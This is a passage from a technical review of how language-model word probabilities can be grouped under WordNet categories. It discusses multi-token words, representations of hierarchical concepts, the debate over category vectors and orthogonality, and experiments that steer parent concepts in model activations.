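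*Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) explains that a tokeniser's vocabulary is a compromise between short strings, which can combine into any word, and long strings, which are more efficient. The vocabulary therefore holds many common words whole, and the tokeniser builds other words from fragments, which often don't match meaningful parts of words.

Most dictionary words need several tokens. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza et al., 2024) compared the vocabularies of three model families (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3) with Open Multilingual Wordnet, which links wordnets in many languages to the English synsets. For most of the models, fewer than 1 per cent of the lemmas were single tokens. This figure doesn't measure how much of a model's probability a grouping of single tokens would cover. It counts every lemma equally, including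 rare words, multi-word expressions and words from many languages, while a model's predictions favour common words, which are more likely to have a token of their own.

The bigger danger is a token that looks like a complete word but may be only the start of a longer one. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron", so the token "mat" has to be at least as probable as "matron", even though the word "mat" makes no sense in that sentence. A program that looks up "mat" in WordNet would add the probability of "matron", a person, to the total for artefacts.

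The token can't show whether the word is finished, because GPT-2 and most current models mark where words begin and not where they end. The space before "mat" is part of the token, but the space after it belongs to the next one. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, and Oh and Schuler arrived at the same correction at about the same time. For a word *w* with pieces s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>k</sub> after a text *t*, it is

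P(w | t) = p(s<sub>1</sub> | t) · p(s<sub>2</sub> | t, s<sub>1</sub>) · … · p(s<sub>k</sub> | t, s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>k−1</sub>) · B(t, w) / B(t)

The first part multiplies the probabilities of the word's pieces. B(t, w) is the probability that the token after *w* starts a new word or ends the text, which excludes cases where *w* is only the beginning of a longer word. B(t) is the same probability just before *w*, and it is needed because the last word of the text might also be unfinished. After "the", for example, the model gives some probability to "ory", which would make "theory".

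Suppose that after "The farmer fed the" the token "cow" has probability 0.040. The token after "cow" starts a new word with probability 0.70, is "hand" with probability 0.20, and is "boy" with probability 0.10. To keep the example short, B(t) is 1 and only a plural "s" can extend "cowhand" or "cowboy".

| Word | Pieces multiplied | With the correction | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow | 0.040 | 0.040 × 0.70 = 0.028 | animal |
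| cowhand | 0.040 × 0.20 = 0.008 | 0.008 | person |
| cowboy | 0.040 × 0.10 = 0.004 | 0.004 | person |
| Sum | 0.052 | 0.040 | |

A program that looks up only the first token assigns a probability of 0.040 to animals and 0 to people. Multiplying token probabilities without the correction assigns some probability to people but still gives "cow" the full 0.040, so the probabilities of the three words add up to more than that of the token they share. Word probabilities computed this way can add up to more than one, as Oh and Schuler prove. With the correction, animals get 0.028 and people get 0.012.

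It is unclear how much this matters for whole tables of totals. Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier analyses, one of reading times and one of word lengths, and the correction changed the measurements but not the conclusions. Both analyses used words in existing texts, and neither grouped them into categories, where a small error can move probability to an unrelated category.

The researcher also has to decide what ends a word. If only a space counts, "cow" followed by a comma is treated as unfinished, and the correction removes probability that should count toward the animal. Pimentel and Meister point out that a researcher who treats punctuation as a word boundary must include punctuation marks among the tokens that can start a new word. They also note that a model can produce the same word through different sequences of tokens, such as "prob" followed by "ability", or one letter at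 a time. An exact calculation would add up the probabilities of all these sequences, though the unusual ones probably contribute little.

The correction takes extra computation because the model must run again after each candidate token. A researcher who already samples continuations to find each word's sense can get the completed words from the same samples. For a single category such as "animal", it may be easier to start from the taxonomy, split every word in the category into tokens, and multiply the probabilities of each word's tokens. This also finds animals whose first token looks like a meaningless fragment.

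### Comparing words that have several vectors

Some methods group words by comparing their unembedding vectors, but a word of several tokens has several vectors. Averaging them loses the order of the tokens. Valois and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2, in which the tokens "ad" and "mit" form "admit" in one order and "mitad", Spanish for "half", in the other. Averaging would give both words the same vector.

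Valois and colleagues instead represent a word as a frame, an ordered sequence of token vectors in which no vector is a combination of the others. Over 99 per cent of the words they examined met this condition. In later experiments they used only lemmas of up to four tokens, since longer ones are mostly compounds and set expressions. The similarity of a word *A* with *k* tokens and a word *B* with *m* tokens is

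ρ(A, B) = Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub> M b<sub>j</sub> / √(k · m)

The sum compares the two words' tokens position by position and stops at the end of the shorter word. *M* is a matrix that corrects for how the model's token vectors vary overall. "Admit" and "mitad" now count as similar only if "ad" and "mit" are similar.

The formula can distort grouping by placing "cowhand" closer to "cow", an animal, than to "farmhand", another farm worker. If every token vector has length one under *M*, "cowhand" and "cow" have a similarity of 1/√2, or 0.71, because they share their first token. "Cowhand" and "farmhand" share only their second token, so their similarity is about 0.5 if "farm" and "cow" are unrelated.

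Valois and colleagues represent a concept by averaging the frames of all the words in its synset. Words' frames had a positive similarity to their own synset's average, while random frames had a similarity close to zero. Part of this difference is automatic, because each word's frame is included in the average. Comparing frames gives a similarity, not a probability, so calculating a category's total probability still requires multiplying the probabilities of each word's successive pieces.

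### Rare words and the cutoff

A cutoff undercounts a category most when the category has many unlikely members. Suppose 400 animal words have a probability of 0.0005 each, or 0.20 in total, and two words for people have 0.10 each. If the program keeps the hundred most likely tokens and the least likely of these has a probability of 0.001, it drops all 400 animals but counts both words for people in full. The linguist's complaint about generAItor's short lists describes the same problem. A better rule is to keep adding tokens until they cover a fixed share of the probability, such as 99 per cent.

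Softmax gives every token some probability, so a category with a very long word list can have a noticeable total even if each word is extremely unlikely. If 4,000 animal words have a probability of 0.000005 each, they add up to 0.02, which is half the total for "event" in the farmer example. A category of 100 words with the same probability would total only 0.0005. Comparing a category's total with its average over many texts, as Resnik's score does, shows whether the total is unusually high or just reflects the number of words.

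Rare words are also easy to misclassify because a dictionary may list only one sense for them, and the text may use another. *Taxonomy Enrichment with Text and Graph Vector Representations* (Nikishina, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a Russian wordnet. The answer key classed the Russian word for "sepia" as a sea mollusc, so the system's suggestions of "colour" and "dye" counted as errors. A lookup based on that entry would group "sepia" with the animals even in a text about old photographs. The option to leave a word unplaced is therefore useful even when WordNet lists only one sense.

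When a category contains few words, its total can also depend heavily on how one of them is read. In the farmer example, "fire" is the only word under "event", so reading it as combustion removes the whole row. "Animal" has four words, and losing the most probable one would still leave a total of 0.42. A table can include the effective number of words, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of the words' shares within the category. This is 1 for "event" and 3.4 for "animal". If the effective number is close to one, the dominant word should be listed in the row.

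### Adjectives and other words without a hierarchy

Because WordNet gives adjectives no hypernyms, noun totals depend on sentence structure. A model's predictions about which animals will be mentioned may be the same for two texts, but an adjective may be more likely to come next in one of them. The animal total is then lower for that text.

A language model could supply the missing links, but the available results are poor. Augello and McCrae tested TaxoLLaMA, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that other researchers had trained on WordNet's nouns and verbs. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the model's top answer is always correct and 50 if the first correct answer is always its second. TaxoLLaMA had scored 54.4 on an English test of hypernyms, but on adjectives it scored 9.4, or 25.8 if the prompt included a definition. Without a definition, 58 per cent of its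 answers contained only nouns. Training it on 211 adjective pairs raised the scores to 23.6 without a definition and 33.3 with one.

Larger current models would very probably do better, but the two human annotators also often disagreed about adjectives, so it is safer to give adjectives their own row and name the most likely ones. A researcher who wants to know what the farmer fed can let the model continue past "hungry" to the noun, but should report that result separately from the next-word totals.

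### Attaching new words to the taxonomy

Only 26 per cent of the entries in Bai and colleagues' vocabulary received WordNet classes, even though the vocabulary consists of whole words. Some of the others are names and new words that researchers could add to WordNet. In this task, called taxonomy enrichment, a program receives a word and has to find the synset that should be its hypernym.

A common way to place a new word in WordNet is to find the words with the closest vectors, treat them as siblings of the new word and propose their hypernyms. If the nearest neighbours of "selfie" were "snapshot" and "portrait", the candidates would be the hypernyms of those two words. The program then ranks the candidates, usually so that a human editor can choose from the top ten or twenty.

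Nikishina and colleagues tested such methods on words added to WordNet between versions 1.6 and 3.0. Their best system's first suggestion was correct 31.1 per cent of the time for English nouns. For nouns added to the Russian wordnet, the best figure was 39.7 per cent. They also sorted the errors by type. Some errors hardly affect a category's total, while others move a word to an unrelated category.

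| Type of error | New word | Expected parent | System's suggestions | Effect on totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related words taken for siblings | "hashtag" (Russian) | tag, label | symbol, short text | Can move the word to another heading |
| Too broad | "smooth snake" (Russian) | non-venomous snake | snake, reptile, animal | None for "animal"; too low for narrower headings |
| Too broad or too narrow | "midweek" | day of the week | time period, week, season | None for "time period" |
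| Missed sense | "latakia" | tobacco; a port city | tobacco | The city's share goes to tobacco |
| Poor vector for a rare word | "falanga", a form of torture | torture | fish, bean, tree | Wrong heading altogether |

Enrichment is more useful here than the accuracy figures suggest because, as with word senses, a total only requires each word to be under the right heading. This doesn't hold for very rare words like "falanga", whose vectors contain too little information. Such words usually have low probability, so they will affect few totals unless a specialist text makes them likely.

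Newer systems are more accurate. *TaxoBell* (Mishra, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) represents each term as a region in a vector space, with a centre for its meaning and a width for its generality. Training pushes each term's region inside that of its parent. This gives the comparison a direction, whereas ordinary vector similarity between "dog" and "animal" is the same both ways. On WordNet terms, TaxoBell ranked the correct parent first 37.1 per cent of the time and in the top five 70.4 per cent, compared with 27.2 and 61.7 per cent for the best earlier method in the comparison. On a taxonomy of medical terms, which is closer to the vocabulary that WordNet lacks, its first choice was right 26.5 per cent of the time.

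*Rank, Chunk and Expand* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to choose the parent. A small trained program first ranks the possible parents and divides them into short lists. The language model then picks a parent from a list, and a second step checks the choice by comparing whole paths up the hierarchy. The paper reports 49.5 per cent accuracy on WordNet terms with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Accuracy fell to 1.5 per cent when the candidates came in random order instead of ranked.

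The system's wrong answers were often close. The evaluation also scored similarity from 0 to 100, with high scores for two terms that share an ancestor far down the hierarchy, and the average over all answers was 84.5. If the correct answers count as 100, the wrong ones must have averaged about 69. With the candidates in random order, nearly every answer was wrong and the average was 39.

These results come from an easier task than placing words in the full WordNet. The test collection consists of 114 parts of WordNet with 10 to 50 terms each, so it has at most 5,700 terms, while Princeton WordNet 3.0 has 82,115 noun synsets. Both systems also receive a definition of the new term, which Nikishina and colleagues consider unrealistic for rare and recent words. On the other hand, Llama 3.1 is small and old by the standards of late 2026. Current models choose well among listed senses, so they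 would probably place new words better too.

The prompt in *Rank, Chunk and Expand* allowed the answer "not found", but the model often returned a related term from the list instead. A program that does this will leave almost no words unplaced, so its table will look complete even though the category totals include misplaced words. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving the model short lists that don't contain the correct heading.

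Other recent systems start from an existing category and ask a model to propose new terms below it. *ReLTEx* (2026) shows the model the category's existing members and prompts it for new ones that are equally specific, ruling out synonyms and broader terms. It then prompts a model to judge each proposal. Taxoria, the system in *Enriching Taxonomies Using Large Language Models* (2026), also checks the proposals and then records where each added term came from, which lets a researcher compute every total with and without the added words.

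### Generating the hypernym

A model can also write a hypernym freely instead of choosing one from the taxonomy. In *Predicting Terms in IS-A Relations with Pre-trained Transformers*, Nikishina, Chernomorchenko and colleagues (2023) tested this with models that are now several generations old. After training on 1,500 examples, the best model reached a mean reciprocal rank of 45.2. It did much better on named entities (62.8) than on general concepts (37.1). The researchers attribute this partly to frequent answers such as "person" and "city", which are easy to learn.

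This is useful for grouping, because names are among the words most often missing from WordNet and usually need only a broad heading. But a freely written answer still has to match a heading. Nikishina and colleagues give the example of a rottweiler, which WordNet classes as a shepherd dog, then a working dog, then a dog. A model that answers "dog" has missed the direct hypernym, but its answer is correct for any total at the level of "dog" or above. For grouping, giving the model the table's headings to choose from, plus "none of these", therefore makes more sense than asking for the exact parent.

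### Reporting the unplaced share

Every method leaves some probability unplaced. A researcher can report it as a separate share or renormalise, rescaling the probabilities of the placed words to total 100 per cent, as in the farmer example. Renormalised totals are easier to read, but they can reverse a comparison between texts.

In an invented example, a model predicts the next word in two versions of a sentence and gives adjectives such as "sick" and "young" much higher probabilities after "a".

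| | "The vet examined the" | "The vet examined a" |
|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| person | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| other categories | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| unplaced: no hierarchy | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| unplaced: missing from WordNet | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| unplaced: unfinished word pieces | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| unplaced: below the cutoff | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| animal, renormalised | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The next word is less likely to name an animal in the second text, but the renormalised figure rises from 0.40 to 0.60 because the program could place a smaller share of the probability, 0.40 compared with 0.90 in the first text.

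Listing the causes separately also shows how uncertain each total is. Adjectives don't name animals, so they can't raise the animal total. The other three rows might include animal words, so the total is between 0.36 and 0.42 in the first text and between 0.24 and 0.34 in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so an animal word is less likely to come next in the second text, whatever the unplaced tokens turn out to be.

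The 0.60 figure is correct for the words the program could place. It is a mistake to read it as an estimate for all words, because that assumes the unplaced words divide among the categories as the placed ones do.

Renormalising over the words that WordNet can place assumes that the unplaced words divide among the groups in the same proportions, which can be badly wrong for names. Suppose that after "The prize went to", a model gives a probability of 10 per cent to words for people, 10 per cent to words for places, 60 per cent to people's names that WordNet lacks, and 20 per cent to function words. Renormalising gives people and places 50 per cent each, although the model gives people at least 70 per cent. If a chart's totals must add up to 100 per cent, the unplaced share can be one of its categories.

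## Do language models arrange words as WordNet does?

Word probabilities can be totaled under any taxonomy, and totals for words grouped by first letter would be as correct as those for "animal" and "person". WordNet's categories are better than alphabetical ones only if the model treats words in the same category alike, so that their probabilities tend to change together from one text to the next. Researchers have looked for signs of this in the unembedding vectors, which turn a model's final state into probabilities, and in earlier layers.

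### What a category vector would be

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) asked what it would mean for a model to represent a category such as "animal" as a vector. They define a category as a set of tokens. The set for a synset contains every token that is a word in that synset or any below it, along with plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. "Dog" is therefore in the sets for both "mammal" and "animal".

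Adding a vector for "animal" to the model's final internal vector *h* should make animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of different animals or of different non-animal words. A token's score is the dot product of *h* and the token's unembedding vector, so adding a vector ℓ to *h* changes the score by the dot product of ℓ and the unembedding vector. The ratio of the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" stays the same only if both words have the same dot product with ℓ. An exact animal vector therefore has the same positive dot product with every animal word and, if the zero point is chosen suitably, a dot product of zero with every other word.

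If models had such vectors, grouping by hypernym would lose very little. In the farmer example, suppose a change in the text moves the model along the animal vector and doubles the weight of every animal word relative to the other words. The total for animals rises from 0.72 to 1.44 / (1.44 + 0.28), or 0.84. "Dog" still has 42 per cent of that total, so the category total would describe the whole change. Park and colleagues don't expect exact vectors in a trained model, but they predict that the products will cluster around the two values.

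### Whitening and the right angle

The theory also makes a prediction about angles, which depend on the choice of scale. Stretching all the unembedding vectors along one direction and shrinking *h* along that direction by the same factor changes the angles between the unembedding vectors but not the model's probabilities.

Park and colleagues set the scale by whitening. This subtracts the average unembedding vector and then rescales the rest so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction, with no correlation between directions:

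g(v) = C<sup>−1/2</sup> (u<sub>v</sub> − ū)

Here u<sub>v</sub> is the unembedding vector of token *v*, ū is the average over the vocabulary, and *C* is the covariance matrix, which gives how much the vectors vary in each direction. If the vectors had only two coordinates, uncorrelated and with standard deviations of 10 and 1, whitening would divide the first by 10. Whitening estimates the scale on which properties that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to, are at right angles.

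To find a category's vector, they look for a direction in which the category's words have high and nearly equal products. If m<sub>c</sub> is the average of the words' whitened vectors and C<sub>c</sub> their covariance matrix, the direction is that of

C<sub>c</sub><sup>+</sup> m<sub>c</sub>

where the plus sign marks a generalised inverse. The length of the vector is the average product of the words with that direction.

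The predicted angle is between a parent's vector and the step from parent to child. Going from "animal" to "mammal" raises the share of mammals among animals, while the animal vector must leave that share unchanged. The theory therefore implies

ℓ<sub>animal</sub> · (ℓ<sub>mammal</sub> − ℓ<sub>animal</sub>) = 0

The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a part at right angles to it. The tests measure this angle by its cosine, which is 0 for a right angle, 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions.

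### The tests on Gemma and LLaMA

The main tests used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers. Park and colleagues kept only synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. The noun synsets are less than 1 per cent of those in Princeton WordNet, and most are broad categories. The researchers also tested noun categories in Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and got largely similar results.

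They first estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words and tested it on the remaining 30 per cent. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the unseen members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. As a control, they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that each category kept its size but its words had unrelated vectors. The unseen members then averaged close to 0.

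This is good evidence that words in a WordNet category resemble one another in the model. But the test may be easier than it looks, because the estimate could use "dog" while the unseen words include "dogs" or "Dog". Park and colleagues don't describe a step that keeps all forms of a word in the same set.

The next test was whether a vector changes one distinction without affecting those below it. The table shows the change in the log ratio of two words' probabilities, with the standard deviation over word pairs.

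| Step added to *h* | Change between these two categories | Categories below | Change between those |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal and reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal and food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete and player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the ratio of an animal word's probability to a plant word's by about 170. The average change between mammals and reptiles is close to zero, but the standard deviation is 1.22, so the ratio for an individual pair often rises or falls by a factor of three or more. The probabilities of animal words therefore shift roughly together relative to plant words, but they also change relative to one another. These figures come from vectors fitted to all the words, including those being compared.

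Categories close together in WordNet also had similar vectors. For example, "mammal" and "bird" share the parent "animal", so under the theory, both their vectors should contain the animal vector. After shuffling, sibling categories were nearly at right angles to each other, but parents and children stayed similar because they still had words in common.

Finally, the cosine between the parent's vector and the step from parent to child was close to 0, as predicted. This result attracted the most criticism.

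### Would any set of words give the same result?

Critics of the paper's first version argued that the method itself produces the right angles. Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Whitening pushes the tokens' vectors further apart. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make them all exactly perpendicular, and even nonsense categories would then fit the theory. Gemma has about 125 tokens for each dimension, so whitening can make their vectors only approximately perpendicular.

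The critics ran the same analysis on words for joy and sadness and on sets of random words, and the plots looked much like those for animals. Unembedding vectors filled with random numbers also gave similar plots. The critics had expected the vectors for opposites to point in opposite directions, and they objected to a method that makes joy and sadness look unrelated.

The reply was that the plot for joy and sadness didn't contain an estimated vector for joy. When one was included, the cosine between the joy and sadness vectors was 0.22. The cosine between the sadness vector and the step from joy to sadness was 0.68, so those two are far from perpendicular. We also have no strong reason to expect opposite words to have opposite vectors, since a passage about feelings can make both "joy" and "sadness" more likely.

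One of the controls added in the published version of the paper replaced the parent with a random category, and the cosine was then far from 0. High dimension alone predicts this, because unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. If two perpendicular vectors have the same length, the step from one to the other has a cosine of −0.71 with the vector it starts from. High dimension alone therefore doesn't explain the values near 0 for real parents.

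Shuffling the vectors did not remove the right angle, because it results from the parent's set of words including the child's. Take a meaningless child category of "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and a parent that also includes "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Suppose all six word vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The dot product of the child's and parent's vectors is 3 × (1/3) × (1/6) = 1/6. The dot product of the parent's vector with itself is 6 × (1/6) × (1/6), also 1/6. Because the two are equal, the parent's vector is at a right angle to the child's vector minus the parent's, even though the categories mean nothing.

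To remove this effect, Park and colleagues estimated each category from a separate random sample of 70 per cent of its words. The real vectors stayed at right angles, while the shuffled ones moved to a cosine of roughly −0.2. They conclude that the right angle reflects meaning.

The samples overlap, because a word drawn for "mammal" has a 70 per cent chance of also being drawn for "animal". Repeating the arithmetic of the six-word example for such samples gives an expected cosine of −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and all the words are perpendicular. The shuffled result is therefore about what overlapping samples of unrelated words should give.

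This shift doesn't occur with real words because they resemble one another. Averaging similar vectors gives much the same result for any large sample, which isn't true of unrelated vectors. The right angle also requires mammals and birds to score about equally on the animal vector, but the estimation method looks for a direction with that property. The surviving right angle is therefore mostly further evidence that words in a category resemble one another, which the test on unseen words had already shown. Here too, different forms of the same word may account for part of the resemblance.

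The right angle also disappears without whitening. The resemblance within categories is a more solid result, but the controls compare WordNet only with random groups, not with another sensible way of sorting words. A set such as "dog", "leash", "kennel" and "vet" might also have a vector that picks out unseen members, in which case the vector for "animal" would be one of many that researchers could find. For their illustrations, Park and colleagues replaced WordNet's subcategories of "animal", which they found unintuitive, with lists of mammals, birds, fish and other groups that they had generated with ChatGPT and checked by hand.

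### Words that occur together

Words in a category may resemble one another in a model simply because they occur near one another in text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, worked out what geometry this would produce. They assumed that how often two nouns occur together, relative to chance, depends on the number of links between them in WordNet:

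P<sub>ij</sub> = P<sub>i</sub> P<sub>j</sub> [C(d<sub>ij</sub>) + ε<sub>ij</sub>]

P<sub>ij</sub> is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* near each other, P<sub>i</sub> and P<sub>j</sub> are the words' own frequencies, d<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between them, and ε<sub>ij</sub> is the part that distance doesn't explain, which the theory leaves out.

They checked the assumption on English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 places apart and giving more weight to closer pairs. Their measure of co-occurrence is

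M<sub>ij</sub> = (P<sub>ij</sub> − P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>) / [½ (P<sub>ij</sub> + P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>)]

which is 0 for words that meet as often as chance predicts and can't exceed 2. Its average fell with distance *d* roughly along the curve 1.967 × e<sup>−1.235d</sup>. The last column of the table converts the curve back into a frequency.

| Links apart | *M* on the fitted curve | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
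|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.01 times |

Most of the effect is thus between words one or two links apart. By four links, the average pair occurs together hardly more often than it would by chance.

The theorem concerns the principal components of the words' vectors, the directions in which the words differ most. Each component gives every word a positive or negative number, dividing the words into two groups. Nava and Wyart proved that in a perfectly regular tree, each component can be chosen to follow either the levels of the tree or a single branching. Among the main components for branchings, those for higher branchings are at least as strong as those for lower ones, so broad categories separate before narrow ones.

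The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose a pattern gives birds positive numbers and fish negative ones. A word outside the animal branch, such as "tree", is equally far from birds and fish, so its similarities to them cancel, and the pattern stays within the animal branch. A branching higher up separates larger groups of words, so its component is stronger.

The example for the fitted curve is a word tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" below those. A component's eigenvalue measures its strength.

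| Component | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing, since all seven words have the same sign | 3.47 |
| 2 | plants from animals | 2.71 |
| 3 and 4 | birds from fish, and flowers from trees | 1.80 each |
| 5 to 7 | mainly the levels of the tree | 1.73, 1.20, 1.06 |

To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart took small trees from WordNet and compared the predicted components with those of two sets of real word vectors. They computed one set directly from the Wikipedia counts, following word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a vector based on the words around it. The other set was Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. In both sets, the components matched the prediction much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the vectors across the vocabulary or within each tree. The match in Gemma held with and without whitening, so it is less open to the criticism of the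 right-angle result.

They also repeated the right-angle test on artificial vectors built from the fitted curve. These reproduced Park and colleagues' result, with cosines near 0 for real parents and far from 0 for random ones. The artificial vectors contain only similarities that decline with distance in WordNet, so this decline is enough to produce the right angle. The right angle is therefore not evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

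This doesn't prove that Gemma's geometry came from word counts, because the theory covers word2vec. Nava and Wyart say extending it to the training of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, is still an open problem. But word counts are a simpler explanation that fits, so anyone who claims that the geometry shows more than word statistics now has to rule that explanation out.

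### What the selection of words leaves out

The words in this study are much tidier than those a model predicts. Nava and Wyart began with 17,566 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma and kept 11,735, assigning each to one synset. Each word therefore has only one place in the tree, though its other uses still affect its counts. They also gave each synset one parent, the one on the longest path to the root, so the parent of "dog" is "canine", not "domestic animal". They then removed synsets without a suitable word and connected the remaining ones directly.

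The main test used trees of 15 words in which every word above the bottom level has exactly two children. WordNet is far less regular, and only 21 words could be the top of such a tree. With trees of 7 words, 144 could, and most of these also matched the theory better than the shuffled versions did. The results show a coarse-to-fine pattern in many parts of WordNet, but not how well WordNet describes the whole vocabulary, with its ambiguous words and uneven branches.

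The averages also hide exceptions. "Dog" and "leash" are far apart in WordNet, yet they surely occur together much more often than chance. In the theory, this belongs to ε, the part that distance doesn't explain. It still matters for grouping predictions, because a sentence about walking a dog may make both words likely.

Co-occurrence also has no direction. The number for "dog" and "animal" is the same in either order, so it can't show which category includes the other, and category totals depend on that.

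In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, Gangloff (2026) tested this on mathematical concepts, whose definitions determine which includes which. Every group in algebra is a monoid, for example, but some monoids aren't groups. For each of 201 concepts, Gangloff averaged a model's internal vectors over texts about the concept and subtracted the average for all concepts. These vectors reflected how close two structures are in the hierarchy, but not which includes the other. Statistics of the words in the texts reflected closeness at least as well, and after Gangloff removed what those statistics explained, the vectors no longer reflected it. Park and colleagues' right angle didn't appear for these concepts either, though most of their names span several tokens, which the original theory doesn't cover.

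The models contained information about direction that the averaging lost. A classifier trained on their internal vectors could tell whether an object is an instance of a structure, but it failed when given word statistics instead. When a study finds only closeness in a model's vectors, the reason may therefore be a limit of its method.

Diera and Scherp (2026) found similar evidence for WordNet's own vocabulary in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*. They trained classifiers on models' internal vectors to sort pairs of words into hypernyms, hyponyms, synonyms, antonyms and unrelated pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers recognised 66 per cent of hypernym pairs and 80 per cent of hyponym pairs on average across the layers, compared with 52 and 59 per cent in GPT-2. Guessing among five equally common types would give 20 per cent. The direction of the link can therefore be partly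 read from the vectors, at least when the prompt presents the two words together.

### Parents in the middle layers

Each unembedding vector belongs to one token and is the same in every text. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the middle layers, where the vectors depend on the text and can represent names that span several tokens. Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, uses hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. In the hierarchy of places, for example, "Tokyo" is below "Japan", which is below "Eastern Asia".

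The method models how a child's vector leads to its parent's. It takes the vector *s* of "Tokyo" at an earlier layer and the vector *o* of "Japan" at a later one. For each training example, it measures how small changes in *s* alter *o*, and the average over the examples gives a linear map:

o ≈ W s + b

The researchers then apply the map in reverse. For each of a parent's training examples, they compute W<sup>+</sup>(o − b), where W<sup>+</sup> is an approximate inverse of *W*. They average the results and scale the average to length 1, which gives a vector for the parent in the space of its children. For each child, they predict the parent whose vector has the largest product with the child's vector.

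The table gives average accuracy and steering success for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy is how often this method picks the right parent. Steering success is how often the model's own answer changes when the old parent's vector is subtracted from the child's and a new parent's vector is added. For example, subtracting the vector for France from the one for Paris and adding the one for Germany is meant to make the model place Paris in Germany. The edit succeeds if "Germany" becomes more likely than "France".

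| Method | Accuracy | Steering success |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's vectors | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The comparison favoured the classifier, which was trained on some of the test data because it can't predict parents that are missing from its training data. The researchers trained the new method's maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

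Two controls support the result. When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the parents in the test data among children at the same level, accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.007, so the method does more than detect that one name is more general than another. When they replaced the steering vectors with random ones of the same length, success fell to 0.0014.

The success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the new parent only has to be more likely than the old one. In a related test with the same model, the new parent was the most likely of all the options in 31 per cent of cases, up from 1 per cent before the edit. When the edits were applied to names they weren't meant for, the model also got 21 per cent of its previously correct answers wrong.

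They also tested whether changing the direct parent affects the levels above it. For example, moving Tokyo from Japan to France should also put it in Western Europe and in Europe. After such edits in Llama 3.1 8B, the new country ranked above the old one 30 per cent of the time, the new region 56 per cent and the new continent 63 per cent. If the change spread up the hierarchy one level at a time, the continent should change no more often than the country. The edit may instead move Tokyo's vector towards European places in general, which would change a broad answer more often than a narrow one.

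### Information that the model barely uses

The results for Qwen3 14B, a model from Alibaba, show how far apart accuracy and steering success can be.

| Model and type of name | Accuracy | Steering success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, organisms | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, people | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 14B, organisms | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 14B, people | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The parent is about as easy to read from either model, but in Qwen3 14B, swapping the parents' vectors seldom changes the answer. Sakata and colleagues take this to mean that the vectors contain the parent, but that the directions they found have only weak control over the prediction. Training a model to follow instructions seems to slightly widen the gap between reading the parent and steering the prediction. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 0.05 lower than in the original model, and steering success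 was 0.07 lower.

A model may use a category even when steering fails, because it may use the category through another direction or the edit may have been too weak. Steering success also depends on the prompt. The main experiments used multiple-choice questions. With a list of plain statements of the form "X is a Y" instead, steering success for organisms in the smaller model, Qwen3 8B, rose from 0.41 to 0.63, while accuracy hardly changed.

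Gangloff found a similar gap in mathematics. Adding a concept's vector had an effect only within a narrow range of strengths, and only in texts where the concept was already relevant. In one model, adding the vector of a more general concept to texts about a specific one raised the frequency of the general concept's name from 0.51 to at most 0.73 per 100 words. A second model, used as a judge, didn't rate these texts as more about the general concept.

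Diera and Scherp also changed internal features linked to hypernymy, but they measured the effect on their own classifier. They state that their results are therefore not evidence about the model's predictions.

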